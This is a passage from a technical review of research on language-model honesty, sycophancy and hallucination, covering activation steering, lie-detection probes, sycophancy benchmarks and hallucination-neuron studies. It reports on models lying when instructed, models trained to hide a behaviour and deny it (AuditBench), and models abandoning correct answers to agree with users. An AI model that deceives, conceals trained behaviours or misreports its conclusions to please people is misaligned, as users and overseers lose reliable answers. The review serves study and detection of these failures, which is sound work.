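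$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,v \quad\text{if } \rho < m,$$

and leaves all other tokens alone. On MASK, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. A gentler version, which moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, reached 75.5%.

These scores seem to count every response except a lie as honest, since Ren and colleagues' figures for the same model give 55.1% without steering. The share of lies therefore fell from about 46% to 19%, a reduction of about 60%. It is less clear how much of that drop came from the model making more true statements, because a more evasive model would also score higher.

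Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, studied where in the network to push. They spread the steering over many layers, with the strength at layer $\ell$ given by

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For instance, with a centre $\mu$ of 16 and a width $\sigma$ of 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. In six of seven models, this weighting worked better than both no steering and steering a single layer. (The paper's conclusion gives five models, not six, for the comparison with single-layer steering.) The table shows honesty on MASK for three models, including Mistral, the exception.

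| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Spreading the push raised the share of honest answers most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.8% to 38.0%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 81.2% that Herbster and colleagues report, because they apparently don't count evasions as honest. Their starting values are close to the rates of explicitly honest answers in Ren and colleagues' results. They are also slightly optimistic, because Góral and colleagues report results on the whole benchmark, including the quarter they used to choose the settings.

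### Belief, obedience or role-play?

All these directions come from telling a model to be honest or dishonest, so they might encode obedience to an instruction to lie, playing a dishonest character, or an evasive tone. Any of these would separate the training examples. Suppressing any of them would also make answers more truthful, because models usually answer easy questions correctly if nothing interferes.

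Some of the evidence fits this objection well. Huan and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B produces a lie on request. In layers 11 and 12, the tokens just before the answer draw information from words such as "lie" in the instruction, and blocking that route disrupted the lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads made it answer correctly almost as often as it did when not told to lie. The same parts mattered much less when the prompt asked for the truth. But a model that failed to take in the instruction to lie would also answer truthfully. A better control would be a different unusual request, such as answering with the second-largest city, to test whether these heads are specific to lying or help the model follow odd instructions in general.

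The readings can also be high when nothing dishonest is happening. Zou and colleagues' lie detector responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in a reply that went on to recommend honesty. Huan and colleagues raise a similar worry about the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which may have learned to recognize text about deception. Those probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary prompts from general ability tests fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side. The steering changed those tokens too, and the model's general performance got worse.

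Transfer tests provide the main evidence on the other side. If a direction still works where nobody has told the model to lie, simple obedience can't be the whole explanation. Huan and colleagues tried theirs on a model that played a salesperson with an incentive to hide a product's faults, and found that moderate steering gave better sales for the same level of honesty. Herbster and colleagues went further:

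- In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%.
- On AuditBench, whose models have learned to hide a particular behaviour and deny it, an investigating program with the steering tool uncovered the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases. An earlier honesty-steering tool had managed about 40%.
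- A version of Llama 3.3 70B that had become less honest after further training on risky financial advice rose from 46.2% to 79.4% on MASK.

The last two results are the most persuasive, because the dishonesty came from the model's training and the researchers had extracted the direction before that training. The game is weaker evidence, because the impostor is a role and a model that lost track of the game would lose, just like one that confessed. The AuditBench result may also partly reflect the original examples, in which the honest reply admitted a past failure, since a direction that makes models more inclined to confess would do well on both.

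The tests therefore count against the narrowest version of the objection, that the direction tracks only the words "be dishonest". They don't establish that it tracks a mismatch between belief and statement. An experimenter could test that by keeping the role and the reply fixed and using a document to change only the belief. The model would play a liar and state that Argentina are champions, once after reading a report that Spain won and once after reading a report that Argentina won. If the direction measures honesty, the two statements should get different scores, because only the first contradicts what the model has read. If it measures role-play, the scores should be the same.

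### Sincere mistakes

Even a perfect honesty direction would not detect hallucinations that are sincere mistakes. The model may have misread the document, or it may have failed to take the document in and answered from outdated memory. If most wrong answers in contextual question answering are of this kind, honesty steering will not correct them.

Huan and colleagues looked for this difference in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared correct answers, wrong answers the model gave while trying to be right, and lies it told on instruction. On a two-dimensional plot, the mistakes lay closer to the correct answers than to the lies, and the three groups became easier to tell apart in deeper layers. Huan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has some imperfect awareness of whether its answers are true.

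The correct answers and the mistakes may lie close together simply because both came from prompts that asked for the truth, while the lies came from prompts that asked for falsehoods. Similar instructions would probably produce this closeness whatever the model believed. The gap between correct answers and mistakes is more informative because the instruction can't have caused it, but it could reflect how difficult or obscure the questions were.

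Zou and colleagues, by contrast, report that their honesty reading flagged hallucinations as well as deliberate lies. If that result holds up, it has two possible explanations. In some hallucinations, the model may have detected a gap and filled it anyway, as the second model did when it invented a deposit, and these would be failures of honesty. Or the reading may pick up uncertainty, which accompanies both lying and guessing. In that case, the direction would be more useful for catching wrong answers but less accurate as a measure of honesty. Even if an honesty direction predicted errors well, that would not show which of the two it detects.

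### Judging honesty from answers alone

Outsiders cannot read a closed model's hidden states, so some researchers measure honesty by behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions they should not have been able to answer confidently. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places and works, a quarter were about events after the model's training, and a quarter were about very obscure facts. The rest came with a short document in which a redaction mark replaced the answer.

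Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient has three parts. Restraint, $R$, is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance, $A$, is the share that are not unqualified false answers. Calibration, $K$, looks only at unqualified answers and is 1 minus the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The total is

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30R + 0.45A + 0.25K.$$

Claude 5 Sonnet came first with 0.81. GPT-5.4-mini came twelfth with 0.41, because it gave an unqualified answer to 72% of the questions and was usually wrong.

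To check whether low scores reflected poor reading, the researchers put the missing values back into 259 of the documents and asked the questions again. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 correctly, a result only Claude 3 Haiku matched. Accuracy across all the models was 99.2%. An inability to find plainly stated facts therefore can't explain the ranking. However, the documents were short and the check was deliberately easy, so harder kinds of reading might still matter.

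It is harder to accept that the ranking measures honesty. Restraint and avoidance overlap, since they differ only by the share of unqualified correct answers, $q$. Substituting $A = R + q$ gives

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.75R + 0.45q + 0.25K,$$

so three-quarters of the weight falls on abstaining and hedging. Imagine a model that abstains on 2,999 questions and gets the last one wrong with a stated confidence of zero. It would score almost exactly 1. A model that answered all 750 obscure questions correctly and with full confidence, and abstained on everything else, would score only 0.925. The score is mainly a measure of willingness to abstain, on questions where abstaining is usually right. A model that has wrongly concluded that an invented institute exists, and describes it, loses as many points as one that makes the institute up knowingly.

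In 95.8% of the matched pairs of document questions, the models declined to answer when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was present, so on these questions, at least, they were not refusing indiscriminately. This is far better than the results of Ming and colleagues, whose passages lacked the answer without any visible gap. A redaction mark shows where a value is missing, but there is no such cue in a lease that simply has no deposit clause.

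The overall ranking is also a poor guide to how models handle documents. Models that did well on invented entities tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, but the researchers found no such association with the document questions. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on documents. With only 14 models, the study could have missed a moderate association.

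The labels are another source of error. A program sorted the replies by fixed rules. When two people labelled a sample of 560 replies, their labels matched each other much more closely than they matched the program's. The program underestimated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, and by less for Claude models than for the others. With the human labels, the four Claude models still ranked in the top four in the sample, but some models moved by up to three ranks.

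Calibration comes closest to comparing what a model states with what its own evidence supports, because the researchers asked for the model's confidence in a separate turn. GPT-5.4-mini was second best on this part, although the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. But a low stated confidence in a wrong answer counts as a success. Suppose a model tells the landlord without qualification that the deposit was £900, but puts its confidence at 10% when asked. It is well calibrated, yet its answer left out a doubt that it was able to report. A model that gives the same wrong figure and claims 95% confidence scores worse, though it may have misread the lease and answered sincerely.

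## Is agreeing with the user the same failure as inventing an answer?

Suppose the landlord's records do show that Ines Varga's deposit was £900. The landlord can still lead a model to a wrong answer in at least three ways.

| The landlord's message | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|
| "I believe her deposit was £1,200. What do the records give?" | "£1,200", which echoes the landlord's opinion |
| "That's not right. Are you sure?", after the model has answered "£900" | An apology and a different figure |
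| "Why did we return her deposit late?", when the records mention no late return | A reason for the delay |

In the first two answers, the model replaces a figure it could have read in the records. In the third, it accepts a false premise and has to invent a reason to fit it, so the answer is both sycophantic and fabricated. This overlap is one reason to look for a common cause.

Most later work on sycophancy starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. The paper also examined whether human feedback contributes to it. In training from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a second network called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. People were more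 likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing answers for a preference model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that models guess because tests that give no credit for abstaining reward confident inventions. Agreeing with the user and inventing an answer could therefore both come from graders who reward the wrong answers, even if the mechanisms inside the model differ.

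### How often current models give way

Simple tests now find little sycophancy in recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with false premises, challenges and similar probes. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. Each combination had about 30 responses, so a model with a true rate of several per cent could easily show none. The highest rate, 6.7% for GPT-5.4-nano on false premises, was two responses. The paper attributes the zeros to the test now being too easy for these models.

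*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) is harder and closer to answering from a document. It uses engineering problems about the forces in trusses, frameworks of bars such as those in bridges. The prompt contains a student's correct solution and the student's claim that it is wrong. The table compares the percentage of correct solutions that models confirmed with the percentage of the same problems they solved themselves.

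| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 70.5 |

On problems they had solved, the proprietary models rejected the student's correct solution 12.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model that can solve a problem may still reject a correct solution to it. Some models confirmed more solutions than they could produce, perhaps because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

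Some of these rejections may be ordinary checking errors that the model would have made without the student's objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation without the user's line. They ran about 760,000 replays on 11 frontier models. The models' ranking by their reaction to a user who asserted the opposite answer barely predicted their ranking when the user merely challenged them. A single sycophancy score for each model therefore depends heavily on what the user says.

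Older results vary just as much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which that question alone changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Among the answers that passed screening in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), challenges without an argument changed 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B.

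It's also unclear whether newer models are generally less sycophantic. Within the Gemini family, the share of correct solutions confirmed in *TrussTutor-Bench* rose from 70.5% in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 98.5% in Gemini 4 Argon. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used judge models to score the severity of sycophancy more broadly and found almost no change between Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43) and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42). A single direct instruction made a much larger difference, reducing average severity from 2.21 to 1.16. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). That audit covers unprompted praise and contrition as well as agreement, so it doesn't show how often either model would drop a right answer.

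### When a user's remark is evidence

Changing an answer when the user objects is not always a failure. For example, a model that finished training before July 2026 may answer that Argentina are the football world champions. If the user objects that Spain won the latest World Cup final, the model should change its answer, because the user is right and could easily have information that the model lacks.

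Bayes' rule shows how far a remark should move a model. Let $A$ be the model's answer, $B$ the user's answer, and $u$ the user's statement that $B$ is right:

$$\frac{P(A\mid u)}{P(B\mid u)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(u\mid A)}{P(u\mid B)}.$$

Suppose only these two answers are possible and users pick the right one 80% of the time. The last ratio is then 0.2 to 0.8, or a quarter. A model that gave $A$ a probability of 0.9 should lower it to about 0.69 and keep its answer, while one that started at 0.6 should lower it to about 0.27 and switch answers.

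Reasonable changes should therefore occur mostly in answers the model was unsure of. Huang and Zhang found that a line from the user had several times more effect when the model was close to undecided. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from items on which the model was certain, and those changes are hard to defend as reasonable updates.

A reasonable model should also trust some users more than others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested this on seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters. They added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often an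 opinion replaced a right answer.

Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, a practitioner or an expert changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, with agreement 13.6% higher on average when the user stated the opinion in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe"). An expert's opinion is about equally good evidence in either form, so the difference looks like deference to the person in the conversation.

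Wang and colleagues projected the hidden states for the three levels of expertise onto a few dimensions, found that they overlapped, and concluded that the models don't represent expertise internally. The dimensions they left out could still contain that information. Models also respond to some signs of reliability. The models Shih and colleagues tested followed a claim much more often when the prompt presented it as definite than as a rumour.

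When a user asks "Are you sure?", that is weaker evidence of an error than when the user proposes a different answer. It is still some evidence if users challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, and a good reason to check the answer again. On questions with a true answer, Huang and Zhang saw one model rework the problem and correct itself, while another gave up right answers without writing out any work. A count of changed answers does not distinguish these two behaviors.

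Changing the answer is dishonest, in the sense used here, if the model's internal evidence still supports its first answer. If the remark has changed that evidence, the model may have given the user's claim too much weight, but it is not misreporting its conclusion. An experimenter could test which has happened by leaving the landlord's remark in the prompt and having someone else ask neutrally for the figure. If the model then answers "£900", its internal evidence probably still supported that figure after the remark.

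The landlord's memory is evidence of what Ines Varga paid, but poor evidence of what the records contain. A model asked about the records should report £900, and can add that the landlord remembers a different figure.

### The case for one cause

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that inventing an answer and agreeing with the user share a mechanism. They looked for neurons (single units inside a feed-forward block) that contribute more when a model gives a wrong answer, and called them hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons.

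They first asked each model trivia questions ten times, without a document, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they measured the size of the neuron's contribution relative to the whole block's output:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector that the block produces, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. If the whole vector has length 10 and the neuron's part has length 0.2, the score is 0.02. They averaged these scores over the words that contained the answer, then trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The H-Neurons are those left with positive weights, and they make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model.

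The table gives the accuracy of this prediction, in percent, for four of the six models, alongside the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half of the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random | Invented entities, H-Neurons | Invented entities, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
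| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |

Gao and colleagues report that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting, but in their own results for Llama-3.1-8B, H-Neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing on questions about invented entities. This exception matters because these questions, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist, test fabrication most directly.

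To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 while the models ran. Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, comply with harmful requests, and abandon correct answers after the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Suppressing them had the opposite effect overall.

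Gao and colleagues call the common factor over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth. This would explain both why a model invents a deposit when the landlord wants a figure and why it changes a correct figure when the landlord wants agreement. The idea is plausible, but the effects were modest. The average slope was about 3.0 in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the multiplier, tripling the neurons' activity raised compliance by only five or six points. The trend also had exceptions. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave way to challenges more often as the multiplier first rose, then less often as it rose further.

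### What silencing the neurons does

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the claim with two related models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The detection result held up. In Gemma, a few neurons predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on Natural Questions.

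They also found that most of these neurons had close substitutes. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron outside the selection. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the penalty in the regression can lead it to select either one and leave out the other. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, they got substantially different sets. No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question.

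They then silenced the selected neurons. If these neurons caused wrong answers, one would expect accuracy to rise, but it fell in both tests.

| Test | Normal accuracy | H-Neurons silenced | Random-neuron comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues take these drops of 2.4 and 0.9 points as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because both were statistically significant. But if the neurons simply produced errors, accuracy should have risen. In MedGemma, the random neurons also changed accuracy more than the H-Neurons did, though they raised it.

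The result doesn't refute over-compliance either, because the scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer. If silencing the neurons made a model abstain more often, the model could invent fewer answers without becoming more accurate, and it would lose accuracy whenever it withheld a right answer. Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately would settle this. Cavus and colleagues also didn't test false premises, misleading documents or challenges from users, so the evidence for a link with sycophancy still comes from the original experiments.

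*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it reports the rate of hallucination. In three models, setting the selected neurons to zero changed that rate by only 0.19 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance. The paper suggests that the neurons may affect compliance without affecting factual accuracy. If so, they are a useful warning sign of invented answers but not an important cause of them, which weakens the case that they are a common cause of both failures.

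### One score with two meanings

Another problem with the evidence on misleading documents is that researchers interpret the same score in opposite ways. Gao and colleagues used the part of *FaithEval* in which documents support false answers to science questions. A model scores a point when it gives the document's answer. Ming and colleagues, who built the test, call a high score faithfulness, but Gao and colleagues call it over-compliance, so they consider a lower score better.

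GPT-4o's score of 47.5% is a weak result under the first reading. Under the second, it means GPT-4o resisted false information in about half the cases.

Either reading can be right depending on the purpose, as with the patient and the proofreader who ask about the misprinted leaflet. But in contextual question answering, where a hallucination is an answer that the document does not support, the second reading reverses the meaning of the result. Amplifying H-Neurons made models follow the document more closely. Suppressing them would then cause more hallucinations on this test, because the models would more often answer from memory instead of from the document.

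This leaves only a weaker form of the common-cause claim. The neurons may make a model go along with whatever the prompt supplies, including a user's opinion, a false premise or a document. They would then influence several behaviours, but they would not be a common cause of errors, because users usually want the model to go along with the document. A developer who suppressed the neurons to stop a model agreeing with the landlord could also make it less likely to report what is in the landlord's records.

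Gao and colleagues could have avoided the ambiguity by using the *FaithEval* questions whose documents lack the answer, because inventing an answer to one of those is an error under both readings. The case for a common cause would be much stronger if suppressing the neurons reduced these invented answers as well as agreement with users, while leaving models just as faithful to documents that do contain an answer.

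### Several kinds of agreement

Sycophancy may not be a single behaviour either. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery. In one of their examples, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and agrees. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion.

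They computed a direction for each behaviour from differences in average hidden states, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered in later layers. The direction for flattery stayed nearly at right angles to both.

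The steering results suggest that the later difference doesn't only reflect whether the model's reply is true, even though one kind of agreement repeats a correct sum and the other repeats an incorrect one. Steering the model along the false-agreement direction made it accept more false claims, but it still agreed with true ones. A direction that simply encoded falsehood should have disrupted both kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues obtained similar results in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

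Other distinctions depend on the model. In a July workshop paper, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) separated factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy. In the factual cases, the assistant corrected a false claim, then accepted it after the user objected. In the opinion cases, it stayed neutral, then adopted the user's view. The researchers trained probes to detect each kind and tested them on both. The table gives the AUROC.

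| Model | Trained and tested on factual | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained and tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for either factual or opinion sycophancy detected the other almost as well, and the two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, the probes transferred poorly and the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama along both directions, with a separate strength for each, reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined direction. When a landlord misremembers a deposit, the model has to resist a factual error, so a fix tested only on opinions might do little for this case in Llama.

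Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and tested it in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, a probe could identify perfectly which of the three motives the model had been given, while a judge that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time.

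Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each mode had its own system prompt and the hidden states could just reflect that text. Jain and colleagues still got 96.7% after removing those prompts, but the situations that induced each mode also differed in wording. Their other results suggest that the modes share much of their mechanism. All three shared a dominant direction and used mostly the same attention heads, and deleting the directions specific to a mode had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the whole layer. These results fit poorly with the abstract's description of the attention circuitry as distinct.

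A model can give way to a challenge by changing its answer or by abandoning it, and an intervention can reduce one without much affecting the other. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing one direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut changed answers by 4.8 percentage points, or about 27% of the original rate, but hardly affected abandoned ones.

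These studies show that "sycophancy" covers several things, but they compare kinds of agreement only with one another. One kind, such as accepting a false premise, could still share a mechanism with inventing an answer.

### Does the model still have the right answer?

If agreeing with the user and inventing an answer are different failures, the difference is most likely that only the model that agrees has the right answer available. Wang and colleagues looked for the right answer inside Llama-3.1-8B with a logit lens, which reads off a provisional answer at each layer. The correct answer became the leading one in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but when the user gave an opinion, the user's answer took the lead at around layer 19.

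They then swapped hidden states between the two kinds of run at layer 32, apparently the model's last. Inserting the state from a run without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap raised it to 47% in runs whose prompts contained no opinion. A state that late has almost become the answer, so replacing it largely replaces one answer with another. The experiment confirms that the user's opinion has changed the hidden state by that layer, but not that the change originates there.

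Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. Their readings suggest a slightly different explanation. When the prompt contained an opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the opinion may have stopped the model from settling on it. In that case, the model had no settled conclusion to misreport. The logit lens can miss information, so this doesn't rule out dishonesty, but it weakens the assumption that the model had the right answer and dropped it to agree with the user.

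Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they identified could already predict wrong answers in base models, before post-training. Sharma and colleagues attribute sycophancy partly to human preference judgments, which shape a model during post-training. If they are right, the two failures may have partly separate origins. But post-training could also strengthen an existing tendency, so a common mechanism is still possible.

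Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two failures more directly in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They grouped a model's internal features into 270 clusters and labelled each by function, such as fact retrieval or contradiction analysis. They call hallucination a representational failure because it mainly involved clusters for retrieving and coordinating facts. Sycophancy showed larger differences in clusters that regulate the response, so they class it as a failure of behavioural control.

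The distinction between the two is less clear in their detailed results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the hallucinating model still retrieved facts, but the clusters that normally check them were less active, which resembles a failure of control. On plain factual questions, the retrieval clusters themselves were poorly coordinated. Inventing an answer may therefore also be more than one failure, and perhaps only some inventions have much in common with agreeing. None of these questions came with a document, so the comparison doesn't yet cover a model that reads £900 in the landlord's records and answers £1,200.

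## Can context reliance, comprehension and honesty together predict wrong answers?

If wrong answers about documents have several causes, a detector could look for signs of each one. Bakman and colleagues built such a detector, called Feature-Gaps. It uses a model's hidden states to measure context reliance, context comprehension and honesty, then combines the three measurements into a risk score for the answer. They posted the paper in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

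Most detectors are rules of thumb that work in practice. Feature-Gaps also has a mathematical argument for why it should work, but its final score is only loosely connected to that argument.

### From uncertainty to a distance

The argument starts with an imaginary ideal model that gives every possible next token the probability it ought to have. If $P^*$ is the ideal model's distribution and $P$ the actual model's, the total uncertainty about a token is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

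$$-\sum_{y} P^*(y)\ln P(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P^*(y)}_{\text{entropy of the ideal}} + \underbrace{\sum_y P^*(y)\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}}_{\text{divergence from the ideal}}.$$

Suppose a user asks who the world champions are and supplies a report that Spain won. The ideal model might begin its answer with "Spain" 70% of the time and with "The" 30% of the time, as in "The champions are Spain". The actual model gives "Spain" a probability of 50%, "The" 20% and "Argentina" 30%. The cross-entropy is then about 0.97 nats, of which 0.61 is the entropy of the ideal model and 0.36 is the divergence between the two models. The entropy (aleatoric uncertainty) exists because there are two good ways to begin the sentence, and no improvement to the actual model would remove it. The divergence (epistemic uncertainty) reflects how far the actual model falls short of the ideal, and it is the part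 a detector should measure.

An earlier formula by Schweighofer and colleagues had $P$ and $P^*$ the other way round. Bakman and colleagues object that the first part of that formula is the entropy of the actual model, so if a badly trained model answered almost at random, the questions would seem very ambiguous even though the fault was in its training.

Nobody has the ideal model, so the second step replaces it with the actual model given a perfect prompt, the one that brings its output as close as possible to the ideal model's on average. The perfectly prompted model has the same weights as the original and differs only in its hidden states. The measured gap therefore leaves out any weakness that prompting can't fix. If a small model can't combine two passages however the user words the request, it also fails with the perfect prompt, and the gap can be zero even though the answer is wrong.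 Bakman and colleagues cite a proof that prompting can make a transformer compute any computable function, but the proof shows only that a suitable transformer exists, not that every 8-billion-parameter model can do this.

The third step turns the divergence into a distance. Both versions convert their last hidden state $h$ into logits $z = Wh$ with the same matrix $W$. If $f(z) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the log-probability of token $i$ is $z_i - f(z)$, so the divergence is

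$$\sum_i P^*(i)\,(z^*_i - z_i) + f(z) - f(z^*).$$

The first term is a weighted average of the differences between the logits, so it can't be larger than $\lVert z^*-z\rVert$, the length of the whole vector of differences. The rest, $f(z)-f(z^*)$, can't be larger than that length either, because the slope of $f$ is never more than 1 in any direction. The matrix $W$ can stretch a vector by at most its norm, $\lVert W\rVert$. Together these give

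$$\text{divergence} \le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^*-h\rVert.$$

The proof is correct, but the bound works in only one direction. The divergence must be small if the hidden states are close together, but it may still be small if they are far apart. For instance, a change in the hidden state that adds 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bakman and colleagues say that the constant $2\lVert W\rVert$ doesn't matter because they need only the relative size of the uncertainty. But an upper bound doesn't preserve order, so the answer with the larger distance may have the smaller divergence.

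In the last step, they write each hidden state as a sum of feature directions $v_i$, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ for the actual model and $\beta_i$ for the ideal one:

$$\lVert h^*-h\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i (\beta_i-\alpha_i)\,v_i \Big\rVert.$$

The full sum is an upper limit for any set of directions that covers the whole space, whatever the directions mean. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the full sum needs at least that many directions. Bakman and colleagues keep three, on the hypothesis that reliance, comprehension and honesty account for most of the gap. They leave out grammar, for example, because current models have mastered it. Without the other directions, the sum is no longer an upper limit. A model that reads a lease correctly and reports honestly but adds up the rent wrongly might have no gap in any of the three.

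### Three contrasts and three weights

To find the directions, the researchers had the model answer each question normally. They then ran the same answer through the model again under pairs of contrasting prompts, as is done to extract honesty directions.

| Reading | One side of the contrast | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | "Just look at the context." | "Use your own knowledge. Ignore the context." |
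| Context comprehension | The document with the right answer appended | The document alone |
| Honesty | "Be honest with your answer." | "Be a liar." |

They subtracted one hidden state from the other and used PCA to find the main axis of the differences in each layer. In Zou and colleagues' method, reversing the sign of every second difference kept PCA from removing the shared shift. The researchers' description doesn't mention this step, but their released code would show how they handled it.

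To take a reading, they average the hidden states over the tokens of the answer and compute the dot product of that average with the direction. They do this in every layer for 256 answers they labelled right or wrong, and keep the layer whose readings best predict the labels.

The gap $\beta_i-\alpha_i$ still contains the unknown ideal coefficient $\beta_i$. Bakman and colleagues assume that $\beta_i$ is a fixed multiple of the actual coefficient, $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$, which makes the gap $(w_i-1)\alpha_i$. They then choose the three weights $w_i$ that best predict which of the labelled answers are right. Under this assumption, a model whose reliance reading is zero also has a reliance gap of zero, so a model that ignored the document completely could appear to match the ideal.

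A made-up example with hidden states of three numbers shows the calculation. The model has answered a landlord's question about a lease, and the three chosen layers give these values:

| Reading | Average hidden state | Direction | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | (2, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
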